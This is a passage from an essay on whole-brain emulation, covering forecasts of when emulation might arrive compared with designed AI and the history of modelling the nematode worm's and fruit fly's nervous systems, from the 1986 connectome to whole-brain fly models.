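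| All | 549 | 170 | 29% |

The difference between 46 percent and zero is far too large to be explained by small samples, and comes from who the respondents were. Those at the general-intelligence conferences were committed to building general AI and had travelled to Oxford for meetings that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The most-cited authors were mostly senior technical researchers, and 71 of the 100 did not reply.

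In 2011, ticking emulation was a weaker claim than circling it. Someone who expected a designed system to be the first machine intelligence could still tick emulation because they thought half-finished emulations would teach AI engineers something. The 46 percent therefore can't be read as the share who expected emulation to come first.

None of the most-cited authors chose emulation, and so far they have been right to be unimpressed by it as a route. But the survey gives little sign that any respondents foresaw what would work instead. Across all respondents, the most popular choice was cognitive science, at 47.9 percent, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, both at 42.0 percent. Artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's language models, came fourth, fifth and sixth, with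 between 35 and 40 percent each. Apart from the split over emulation, Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups, so the most-cited authors do not seem to have had better foresight than the rest.

### Newer odds on which comes first

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, opened the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* in November 2016. By October 2025, 434 forecasters had contributed, and their combined estimate was 1.3 percent.

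The 1.3 percent forecast on Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* is slightly less damning than it looks because of the question's rules. The answer is "yes" only if a working, lasting and sane human emulation, based on the brain's connectome, arrives before any other digital system that matches most or all core human abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question is void, so an emulation that came first in 2075 would not count. The forecast therefore assumes that somebody succeeds within a few decades, which favours the faster route. However, most forecasters on the site expect designed AI well before 2060, so removing the deadline would probably not change the number much.

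Respondents gave emulation better odds in a survey on a similar question. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields what kind of computer system would first have subjective experience. The median estimates were 50 percent for machine learning, 15 percent for brain simulation, 10 percent for other kinds of system and 20 percent for "never".

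The question was about consciousness, which favours emulation. The same respondents thought a brain simulation more likely than a machine-learning system to be capable of experience (medians of 88 and 70 percent). Some of the 15 percent must therefore come from scenarios in which machine learning reaches human-level ability without being conscious, so the figure probably overstates how likely respondents thought emulation was to produce the first machine intelligence. The sample also leaned towards people who already took digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad warn. Several respondents cited the record of large brain simulation projects as a reason for doubt, and suggested that emulations would come first only if machine learning stalled.

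### Dates for a human emulation

A few forecasts of when emulation will arrive are now old enough to check. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 89 people voted on when we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Sixteen said we already did or would within ten years, and they were wrong. Forty-five chose "within the next 100 years or more" or "never".

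In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, but none had been built by 2019. His promise spread around the world, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

The most explicit forecast is a model by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and collects the results. Sandberg assumed that emulation becomes possible when the last of three things is ready:

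T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For hardware, each run used a randomly drawn level of detail, centred roughly on ion channels and membrane voltages, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. A curve fitted to past improvements then gave the year in which that budget would buy enough computing. In each run, serious work on scanning would begin at some point in the next 30 years and take around a decade. The timing of the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model had a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

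Across 100,000 runs of Sandberg's model, the median date for brain emulation was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040. These figures exclude the fifth of runs in which computers never became good enough. Sandberg also assumed that a brain scan can be turned into a running model, because he saw no way to estimate the probability of that.

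The choice of computing curve alone moves the forecast date by more than fifty years. An earlier version of the model used a different dataset and gave a median of 2059, but in 51 percent of its runs the hardware never became good enough. Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the curve made the cost of computing soon reach an absolute floor. Sandberg also tried a plain exponential with no floor, which followed the slower long-run trend in computing and moved the median later, to 2115.

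A second reason not to rely on the 2064 date is that the model may misidentify the main bottleneck. Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of the successful runs, and neuroscience in only 35 percent, but the researchers who surveyed the field in 2025 said the bottleneck was experimental data. If they are right, the date depends mostly on the neuroscience term, for which Sandberg had the least basis. Sandberg acknowledged that the model was in many ways a combination of "the author's own guesses", but it is useful because anyone can see those guesses and change them.

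Schons led the 2025 report on the state of the field and published his own dates the following year in an essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*. He expects that a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could exist within three to eight years. If that works, he suggests a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these timelines optimistic and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which extends his human range to nearly 2100. He based the dates on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology, and he assumed that someone would pay for the work.

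The mouse date is hard to reconcile with some of Schons's other findings. In his guide to the field, he warns that recording a whole mouse brain neuron by neuron may not happen until late this century, "if at all". According to the essay, researchers will instead learn to infer activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue. Schons calls that approach speculative. It may work, but the 2030s forecast depends on it, and nobody has demonstrated it at that scale.

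Neuroscientists as a group expect a longer wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 of them, some specialists in memory and the rest people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For the human, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2075 and a 90 percent chance by 2200.

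Only 12.1 percent of the invited memory specialists and 7.3 percent of the other invitees took part. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have especially attracted emulation enthusiasts. That makes this a better sample of working neuroscientists than the Oxford poll was of AI researchers, though still not a good one.

Schons expects an emulation of a fly, with about 140,000 neurons, by the mid-2030s, while the neuroscientists do not expect one of a worm, with about 300, until 2045. They disagree partly because they were forecasting different things. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a copy whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from that of the original animal, which is an individual emulation on the ladder of success. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, which would make them species-generic. This difference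 probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a worm has hardly any memories or habits of its own that a generic copy could lack.

Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) falls between the two. In October 2025, the combined estimate of its 173 forecasters was November 2073.

| Forecast | Made | Middle estimate for a human | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
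| Sandberg, main version, if emulation ever arrives | 2014 | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | 2125 | 2075 (10% chance) to 2200 (90%) |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 2073 | not given |
| Schons, optimistic case | 2026 | late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later |

None of these dates has arrived, so we can't yet tell which forecaster was right about emulation, but we can look at what has happened to its competitor since the forecasts were made.

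### Designed AI against the 2011 definition

The evaluator METR measures how long a task AI systems can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that this length was about an hour and had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Newer models handle much longer tasks.

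A system can have a 50 percent success rate on software tasks without being able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2011 form named scientific creativity, common sense and social skills, and the evidence differs for each.

Scientific creativity is the easiest of these to check, because a proof or an algorithm either works or doesn't. The Oxford form also asked respondents which milestone would make them expect human-level machines within five years. Eight of the 24 written answers mentioned emulation, usually of a mammal such as a dog or a monkey. Nobody has built any of these emulations. But two of the eight also named milestones for designed AI, which were artificial mathematicians as good as the best human ones and artificial computer scientists that develop useful new algorithms.

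Designed AI has made much progress towards both. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems have since been used on open research problems. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and repeatedly improve them. Google has used one of its algorithms to schedule work across its data centres.

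Common sense and social skills are harder to test. Two of the Oxford answers included the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Language models can often do this in short typed exchanges, but such exchanges cover only a small part of what a nurse or a manager does with other people.

On this evidence, designed AI meets parts of the 2011 definition, but nobody has shown that it meets all of it, so the claim that emulation will come first is still open if read strictly. For the claim to come true, designed AI would have to fall short of the definition until at least the late 2040s on Schons's optimistic schedule, or until the 2120s on the neuroscientists' median. The METR trend shows no sign of a stall that long. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system, as the site defines it, in November 2030, 43 years before their date for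 a human emulation.

### What the leading systems took from the brain

No leading AI system came from a brain scan, and there is no complete scan of a human brain at the level of synapses. According to Schons, only worms and fruit flies have fully reconstructed connectomes.

Neuroscience did contribute, mostly early on. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold, and artificial neural networks descend from that idea. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima arranged such units in layers modelled on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. His design influenced later image-recognition networks.

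The most important parts of current language models have a different history. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017 to improve machine translation. Engineers train it with backpropagation, which uses each error to calculate how to adjust every connection. Neuroscientists dispute whether brains do anything similar. Schons writes that these networks "have very little in common with actual brain tissue".

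This makes it hard to score the other two options in the Oxford poll. A respondent who circled "substantially inspired by biology" could point to the artificial neuron, and one who circled "completely artificial" could point to the transformer and the way engineers train it. The form had no definition of "substantially". The leading systems are not emulations under either reading.

Recently, AI has also helped neuroscience. Google Research's PATHFINDER, a neural network trained on thousands of human-verified neurons, checks whether a traced cell looks biologically plausible. Schons estimates that it cuts the human proofreading needed for a connectome by a factor of about 80.

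## Experiments with the worm's 302 neurons

Schons and the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 disagreed about dates, but both expected small animals to be emulated before people, which is also the order in the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who held that anyone designing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and propose experiments to check them. Brain emulation rests on several such assumptions, including scale separation. Researchers could find out whether one of them is false at much lower cost in a worm than in a mouse.

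### The staged plan

The roadmap has two phases. In the first, researchers develop their methods on small pieces of tissue and find out how much detail a model needs. The second begins once they have an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a running model with little human help. The main task is then to apply the same methods to larger and larger brains.

| Milestone | Question it should answer |
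|---|---|
| Ground-truth cases | Do scans and models give the right results for biological systems whose workings researchers already know? |
| Level of detail | Does scale separation hold in brains, and if so at what level? |
| Organism simulation | Can a model built from typical data for a species control a body in an environment? |
| Deducing function | Does a scan reveal every functional property the model needs? |
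| Complete inventory | Can researchers list the electrical properties of every cell and synapse in a nervous system, as well as the connections? |
| Partial emulation | Can data from one scanned brain produce a working part, such as a retina? |
| Organism with a fixed set of neurons | Does the pipeline work for a whole, simple nervous system, such as a worm's? |
| Invertebrate that learns | Does a copied snail or insect behave properly, and does it remember what the original learned before the scan? |
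| Small mammal | Can the method cope with the anatomy of a mouse or rat brain? |
| Large mammal | How well do individuality, memory and skills survive, and is the procedure safe? |
| Human | Can people interact with the result? |

Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers might skip the worm, with its fixed set of neurons, and emulate a more complex invertebrate first. Learning only becomes a requirement at that later stage, so a worm emulation could pass its own test without being able to form a memory.

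Zanichelli and colleagues keep the same order but rely more on the small animals. Recording a whole mouse or human brain cell by cell is so far off that modellers will have to infer what most of its neurons do from their structure and molecules. The 2025 report recommends learning to do this with a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, find out which details an emulation needs, and work out the rules that connect structure to function. They would then apply those rules to mammals.

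This strategy relies more on the worm than the 2008 plan did. If nobody can learn the rules in an animal where almost everything is measurable, modellers will have little basis for guessing them in a mouse. The strategy could also fail later if the rules differ between worms and mammals.

### Why researchers chose the worm

*The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how the worm became a laboratory animal because Sydney Brenner, who had helped to discover how genes carry information, wanted the wiring diagram of a nervous system. He looked for an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behaviour and a nervous system small enough to describe completely. The fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, had too many. Brenner searched the zoological literature and gave candidate species to Nichol Thomson, an electron microscopist, to slice and photograph. In 1963 he asked a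 colleague in California for a culture of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm one millimetre long. Thomson's first attempt failed because he had picked a larva with an impenetrable skin, but an adult gave a clear image.

Most adult worms are hermaphrodites with 302 neurons. Every hermaphrodite has the same ones, so each neuron has a name. Researchers can therefore measure one neuron in one worm and another neuron in a second worm, then combine the results, which they can't do with mice. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single neuron in a rodent's cortex receives input from thousands of others, about as many connections as the whole worm has.

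The worm is also transparent, so experimenters can watch and stimulate its neurons without surgery. It goes through a generation in three and a half days and costs little to keep. Most of its neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so a slow recording probably misses less than it would in a mammal. A home computer can run a model of the whole nervous system.

With only 302 neurons, the worm follows chemical trails to food, seeks a preferred temperature, lays eggs, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm.

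### What the 1986 map contained

*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) is based on electron microscope photographs of worms cut into sections about 50 nanometres thick. The team had hoped to trace the neurons by computer, but the room-sized machine in their laboratory had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not do the job. Eileen Southgate and John White did most of the tracing by hand, with coloured pens, on about 8,000 prints, and the project took 15 years.

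White and colleagues sorted the 302 neurons into 118 classes. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that pass electric current directly from cell to cell. Counts still differ between sources, and WormAtlas' *Nervous System* gives about 6,400, 1,500 and 900 respectively.

White and colleagues pieced together the map of the worm's nervous system from several animals because none of their series of sections ran the whole length of a worm. They joined overlapping stretches from three adult hermaphrodites and a male, and used a larva as a check. A major gap remained in the nerve cord along the belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, published in 2011, earlier attempts to complete the diagram had assumed without justification that some neurons were representative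 of others.

Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. Nobody knows how much this matters for a model, but it makes the composite a poor basis for emulating any particular worm.

The map explained some behaviour very well. It showed a few neurons under the skin that looked like touch sensors. Those in the tail were wired to the circuit for crawling forwards, and those in the head to the circuit for crawling backwards. When Martin Chalfie and John Sulston killed these cells with a laser, the worms stopped responding to a gentle stroke from an eyebrow hair. Other behaviours were harder to trace. Nearly four decades after the map appeared, Emmons wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the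 C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (2024) that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour were still incompletely described and that many neurons had no known function.

### What the map left out

Take just two neurons, with a synapse from the first to the second. A very simple model of the second neuron's voltage u is

τ · du/dt = −u + w · s(a)

Here a is the first neuron's voltage, s(a) is how much transmitter it releases at that voltage, w is the strength of the synapse, and τ sets how quickly the second neuron responds. The wiring map establishes that w isn't zero but doesn't give its sign, so the first neuron might excite the second or inhibit it. The size of the synapse is only a rough guide to the size of w, and the map contains nothing about τ or the shape of s. In a 2013 passage that Haspel and colleagues quote, the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve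 Marder wrote that nobody could "go from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons".

Knowing which transmitter a neuron releases helps, but it can mislead. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has a synapse onto the neuron AIY and excites it, although the genes active in the two cells suggest that AFD inhibits AIY. The excitation occurs because AFD also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

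Neuropeptides cause a second difficulty. They can drift through the fluid between cells and act on neurons that have no synapse with the sender. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that peptide signals might act over a considerable range and leave no trace in micrographs, and that currents could leak between neighbouring fibres. The worm uses peptide signals heavily. Its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and by 2023 researchers had identified 461 pairs of peptides and receptors.

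Data on the electrical behaviour of most of the cells are also missing. To measure it directly, experimenters have to cut open an immobilised worm and attach a fine glass pipette to one cell at a time, a technique called patch clamping. They have done this for only a small part of the nervous system, so the roadmap's "complete inventory", for which Sandberg and Bostrom used the worm as their example, still doesn't exist.

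### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

Researchers began modelling the worm before these data existed. They modelled the physics of its crawling in 1991, and a Japanese group simulated its motor control in 2005, using machine learning to fill in missing values. OpenWorm, an international volunteer project that began in 2011, was more ambitious. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described its aim in *OpenWorm* as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They built the software in modules so that others could change a part or add new data.

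The two main modules are c302, which simulates the neurons, and Sibernetic, which simulates a soft body in fluid or gel. c302 can model the neurons at different levels of detail, from integrate-and-fire points to cells with many compartments and ion channels. The project's 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the two modules fit together and discusses possible future virtual experiments in which a user could delete any connection. At that time, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back, so the model was not yet fully embodied.

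OpenWorm can produce basic crawling but has not reproduced the worm's full behaviour, including its learning and its navigation by smell and temperature. Its developers had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they borrowed values from related channels in other species. Haspel and colleagues admire the project but conclude that "Data was the limiting factor all along." They add that modellers can't work out the missing values from behaviour, because many sets of neuronal properties produce the same behaviour.

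Other groups simplified the cells and kept more of the network. *Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) describes a model with 279 neurons, all except those in the throat and a few with no connections. The model turns neural activity into muscle forces and feeds outside forces on the body back to the neurons. It produces typical crawling movements when the user injects current into chosen neurons.

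The most detailed model so far is BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024 and uses parts of OpenWorm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it includes 136 of the 302 neurons, or 45 percent. Each one consists of many compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel between them. Its developers set the parameters in three steps:

1. They adjusted five representative neurons until their electrical responses matched patch-clamp recordings of the real cells.
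2. They assigned the remaining neurons to functional groups and gave them parameters to match.
3. They ran an optimisation procedure that changed the properties of the connections until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings of real worms.

The simulated body has 96 muscles. The worm senses a chemical attractant, its network drives the muscles, and the movement changes what it senses next. It moves towards the attractant in a realistic zigzag. When the modellers removed the neurons' fine branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, the network's activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well.

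BAAIWorm is an advance on OpenWorm, but it is far from an emulation. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, well short of the 90 percent that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model. The optimisation sets the connection strengths beforehand and they stay fixed while the worm moves, so the model can't learn. Its match with the calcium data is also fairly loose. The developers compared how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together in the model and in the recordings, on a scale from −1 to 1. They report a mean squared error of 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28. Because they fitted the connections to recordings of this kind, the agreement is not an independent test of whether the connections are right.

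The zigzag is weak evidence for the same reason. An optimiser with thousands of adjustable values can often find some combination that produces the desired movement. Researchers have even trained a simulated worm network to walk in the body of a fly, something worm brains did not evolve to do. To tell whether a model works like the animal or has only been fitted to its movement, researchers need to disturb both in the same way and see whether they respond alike.

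Another approach predicts neural activity without copying the mechanisms that produce it. In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of artificial neural network to forecast the neurons' activity. The forecasts were good for up to about 20 seconds. For the type of network that improved most steadily with more data, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, extending the forecasts from 20 time steps (about 14 seconds) to 180 (about two minutes) would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. This estimate assumes that halving the error doubles the length of a good forecast. The networks also predict only undisturbed activity, without senses or movement, so they are at best simulations rather than emulations.

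### Stimulating one neuron at a time

The best test of how far wiring determines activity came from a Princeton laboratory. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated single neurons with light and recorded how the rest of the worm's head responded. They needed a special strain because, with the usual combinations of tools, the light used to measure activity can also activate the neurons. *TWISP* describes the strain, in which every neuron carries a protein that responds to violet light, a calcium indicator that works with other colours, and a set of coloured labels that identify the cell.

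Randi and colleagues held 113 awake worms still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron with light for a third or half of a second. They stimulated the first neuron and recorded the second in 23,433 pairs, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The remaining 94 percent cannot all be counted as unconnected, because many passed neither the test for a connection nor the test for its absence.

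The wiring partly predicted which neurons influenced each other. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to do so than pairs several steps apart. But a large share of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection, and in some pairs with almost no wiring between them, one neuron responded strongly to the other.

To make the comparison fair, Randi and colleagues had to allow for signals that travel by indirect routes. They built a model of the whole network, with connection strengths from the wiring map, signs inferred from gene activity, and standard assumptions about timing. They stimulated each model neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones using

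R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based model scored below 0 even after Randi and colleagues rescaled its predictions by the best-fitting constant, so guessing the average would have predicted the size of the responses more accurately.

Wrong signs and strengths for the connections could have caused the mismatch, so Randi and colleagues next fitted these to the measurements, using only the connections in the wiring map. The agreement improved but was still poor, which suggested that some signals travelled by other routes. They then tested 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides and certain other signals normally. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring better, though still not well.

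The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the model predicted that three types of neuron some steps away would not respond to it. They responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only outside synapses. These signals were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second, so modellers can't treat them all as a slow background influence.

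Randi and colleagues discuss the experiment's limits. Their strain is unhealthy and crawls at about a fifth of normal speed or less. They could detect inhibition only in neurons that were already active, and responses varied between trials and between worms. Errors in the model's assumptions about timing would also lower its score. But the directly wired pairs that failed to respond are puzzling regardless of the model.

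They also used their measurements to predict patterns of activity in undisturbed worms. Synapse counts predicted these patterns poorly, the wiring-based model did somewhat better, and a simulation based on the measured responses did best. This is encouraging for emulation because it shows that the worm's activity is not too complicated to model, and that models improve when modellers can measure function instead of guessing it from structure.

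*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a paper on what neuroscience could offer AI safety, treats the size of this problem in larger animals as unknown. Peptides spread by diffusion, which may work much better in a body one millimetre long than in a mammal's brain. If signals outside synapses matter less in larger animals, wiring might predict a mouse's activity better than a worm's, though data on signs, strengths and electrical properties would still be missing.

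### A plan to measure the whole system

Haspel and colleagues want to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. They compare simulating the worm's nervous system to simulating a microchip, which requires a list of the transistors, a diagram of how they connect, and a rule for how each one's output depends on its input. The list and the diagram exist for the worm, but the rule for each neuron, which they call its input-output function, is missing and may change with the animal's internal state. To find it, experimenters have to stimulate the neuron's inputs, singly and in combination, and record its output.

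The plan is mostly to automate the experiments. Tiny channels would carry worms to a microscope and line them up ten at a time, paralysed. A flash of light would activate whichever neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, while the microscope recorded all the others at least ten times a second. Software would identify each cell by its colours. Technicians would then use expansion microscopy on some of the same worms to map their wiring and molecules. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one such setup could process 50,000 worms a year, and that this is clearly enough to measure the effects of all the roughly 90,000 pairwise stimulations.

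One proposal is to keep the optics simple by breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive protein, so that an average worm has two such neurons. Among 50,000 worms, a particular neuron would respond to light in about 330, but a particular pair would respond in only 50,000/150², or about two. That is a small sample, given how much responses varied in the Princeton experiment. Repeated flashes, several setups running in parallel and a model that pools similar cases would all help. There are about 4.5 million combinations of three neurons, so modellers would have to rely on inference for those.

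Haspel and colleagues would judge success by comparing perhaps a thousand digital worms with a thousand real ones. The digital worms would differ slightly, with parameters drawn from the measured variation between animals, and should react to any stimulus in the same way as the real ones. They should crawl, turn, feed, defecate, lay eggs and mate. The criteria exclude learning because it takes longer than the few minutes each recording would last, so even a complete success would fall short of a species-generic emulation.

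*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, makes a similar case but starts with molecules. It argues that the existing datasets are too small for a whole-worm model and hard to combine, because the molecular, wiring and activity data came from different worms. With all three from the same animals, modellers could try to predict a neuron's behaviour from the molecules in it. They could then test the model by removing an ion channel from it and comparing the result with a worm that lacks the gene for that channel. Predicting behaviour from molecules is the part of the programme that would matter most for mammals, where nobody expects to record every cell.

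Zanichelli and colleagues report that no detailed budget for the Haspel proposal was public as of September 2025. Recent modelling has been on a smaller scale. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, covers a core group of neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The modellers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the results with the Princeton measurements, which is the right kind of test. Without stimulation, the network settled into a state that favours forward movement, as other work suggests the real one does. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from 2026, represents each neuron as a single electrical compartment and uses the network to study particular behaviours, such as how the worm steers towards salt by comparing concentrations as it swings its head.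 Both are useful studies of parts of the problem, but neither faithfully models the whole worm.

### Forty years without a faithful worm

The worm's wiring map is now forty years old, and nobody has a model that behaves like the animal. Sceptics see this as a warning about the whole plan to emulate brains. The worm has only 302 neurons, compared with 86 billion in the human brain. Thousands of scientists have studied it, and they know its wiring better than any other animal's. If researchers can't emulate the easiest whole animal, there is little reason to trust a schedule for the harder ones.

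Defenders reply that researchers did not spend most of those forty years trying to emulate the worm. Experimenters could not control its neurons with light until 2005, and could not record many at once until later. The worm bends constantly, so software has to track each neuron as the nervous system changes shape. One of the best datasets on freely moving worms covers about 150 neurons in the head, in some 60 animals for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two snapshots a second. As of the 2025 report, nobody had recorded 90 percent of a worm's neurons at once on a large scale. The work was also scattered among laboratories with narrow grants, and nobody had set up a focused research organisation for the worm, a type of body designed for large projects that combine many specialities. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called in 2021 for an institute that would bring the necessary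 specialists together.

This defence is largely right about the past. Earlier projects lacked the measurements needed for a fair test, and the results since 2023 suggest that better measurements produce better predictions. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who models small nervous systems digitally, calls the worm the most promising and scientifically grounded path to emulation, even though attempts to emulate it have so far failed.

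But if emulation of the worm is late because its neurons are hard to record, emulation of a mouse will be later, since a mouse's brain is opaque and has about 70 million neurons. The only way to avoid recording them is to infer function from structure, which the 2008 roadmap listed as a separate milestone. The first serious attempt at this in the worm, where researchers have the most data, scored worse than guessing the average. Richer scans that show molecules as well as wiring may do better. Until someone shows this in the worm, the plan's later stages depend on a method that has not worked in the first.

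The worm is also hard to generalize from, because most of its neurons don't spike and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. A mammal might be easier to model in these respects, so forty years of failure with the worm don't prove that larger brains are impossible to emulate. Even a perfect digital worm would leave open whether the method works on neurons that spike.

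## Experiments with whole fly and fish brains

Many neurons in fruit flies and zebrafish spike, as mammalian neurons do, so these animals allow a test of emulation that the worm doesn't. Researchers can also slice and image either animal's whole brain. The fly has better wiring maps, but the zebrafish larva has better recordings because it is transparent, which lets a microscope follow activity in most of its brain at once.

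### From half a fly brain to a whole nervous system

Brenner rejected the fruit fly in the 1960s because it had too many neurons. Software that traces neurons has since made the fly a practical choice. In 2020, Google's connectomics team and its collaborators released a map of half a female fly's brain, checked by people, with 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the map as a record at the time.

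The FlyWire Consortium finished the first map of a whole adult female fly brain in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, and published it in 2024. The map contains about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Mineault estimates that proofreading its first version took 33 person-years. With a map of the whole brain, modellers could trace every route that signals from a sensory neuron might take.

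The FlyWire map stops at the neck. The motor neurons that move a fly's legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. Descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the cord, but the map lacks the far ends of their fibres. By 2024 other teams had mapped nerve cords, but from different flies, so a modeller had to guess which fibre in one animal matched which in another. A map first shared in 2025 covers one female's brain and cord together, so modellers can trace these fibres within a single animal.

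In September 2026 the Janelia research campus, Google and their collaborators published a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fruit fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and covers the central brain, the optic lobes behind the eyes and the nerve cord. Researchers can now compare the sexes neuron by neuron, and one type of neuron has two extra branches in the male. Where the sexes are alike, researchers can begin to see how much the wiring varies between individuals.

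The male map has about a fifth more neurons than FlyWire's but two and a half times as many synapses. Some of the extra synapses are in the nerve cord, but a gap this large is probably also due to differences in how the two projects detected and counted synapses. Most fly modellers set the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, so these differences matter for their models.

The fly is a favourable case for this kind of modelling. Mineault points out that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring drives much of what they do, whereas learning shapes more of the function of a mammal's cortex. In the fly's compass circuit, for example, the neurons form a physical ring, and activity moves round it as the fly turns. A model built from wiring may therefore work less well in a mouse than in a fly.

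### A whole-brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They didn't train it. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with a second variable g for the input that has recently arrived:

τ_m · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + g

τ_g · dg/dt = −g

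The voltage u drifts towards its resting value plus g, while g itself fades away. The model took shape in four steps:

1. Every neuron received the same constants, mostly from earlier work on flies. It rests at −52 millivolts and spikes at −45. The voltage responds with a time constant τ_m of 20 milliseconds, and g fades with a time constant τ_g of 5.
2. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. When a neuron spikes, this amount is added to g in the next neuron after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds.
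3. The sign of each connection depends on the sender's neurotransmitter, which software had predicted from the microscope images. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate inhibit, and all others excite.
4. Shiu and colleagues made chosen sensory neurons fire at a set rate and recorded which other neurons responded over one simulated second. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

They adjusted only one number, setting it to 0.275 so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

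These constants determine how much input makes a neuron fire. The voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts, and 7 divided by 0.275 is about 26, which suggests that 26 synapses active at once would be enough. That would be right if each input went straight into the voltage. But the input goes into g, which fades four times faster than the voltage can respond. If n excitatory synapses act at the same moment on a resting neuron, the solution of the two equations is

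u(t) − u_rest = (0.275 · n / 3) · (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

with t in milliseconds. This peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.043 · n millivolts. To reach 7 millivolts, n has to be about 162.

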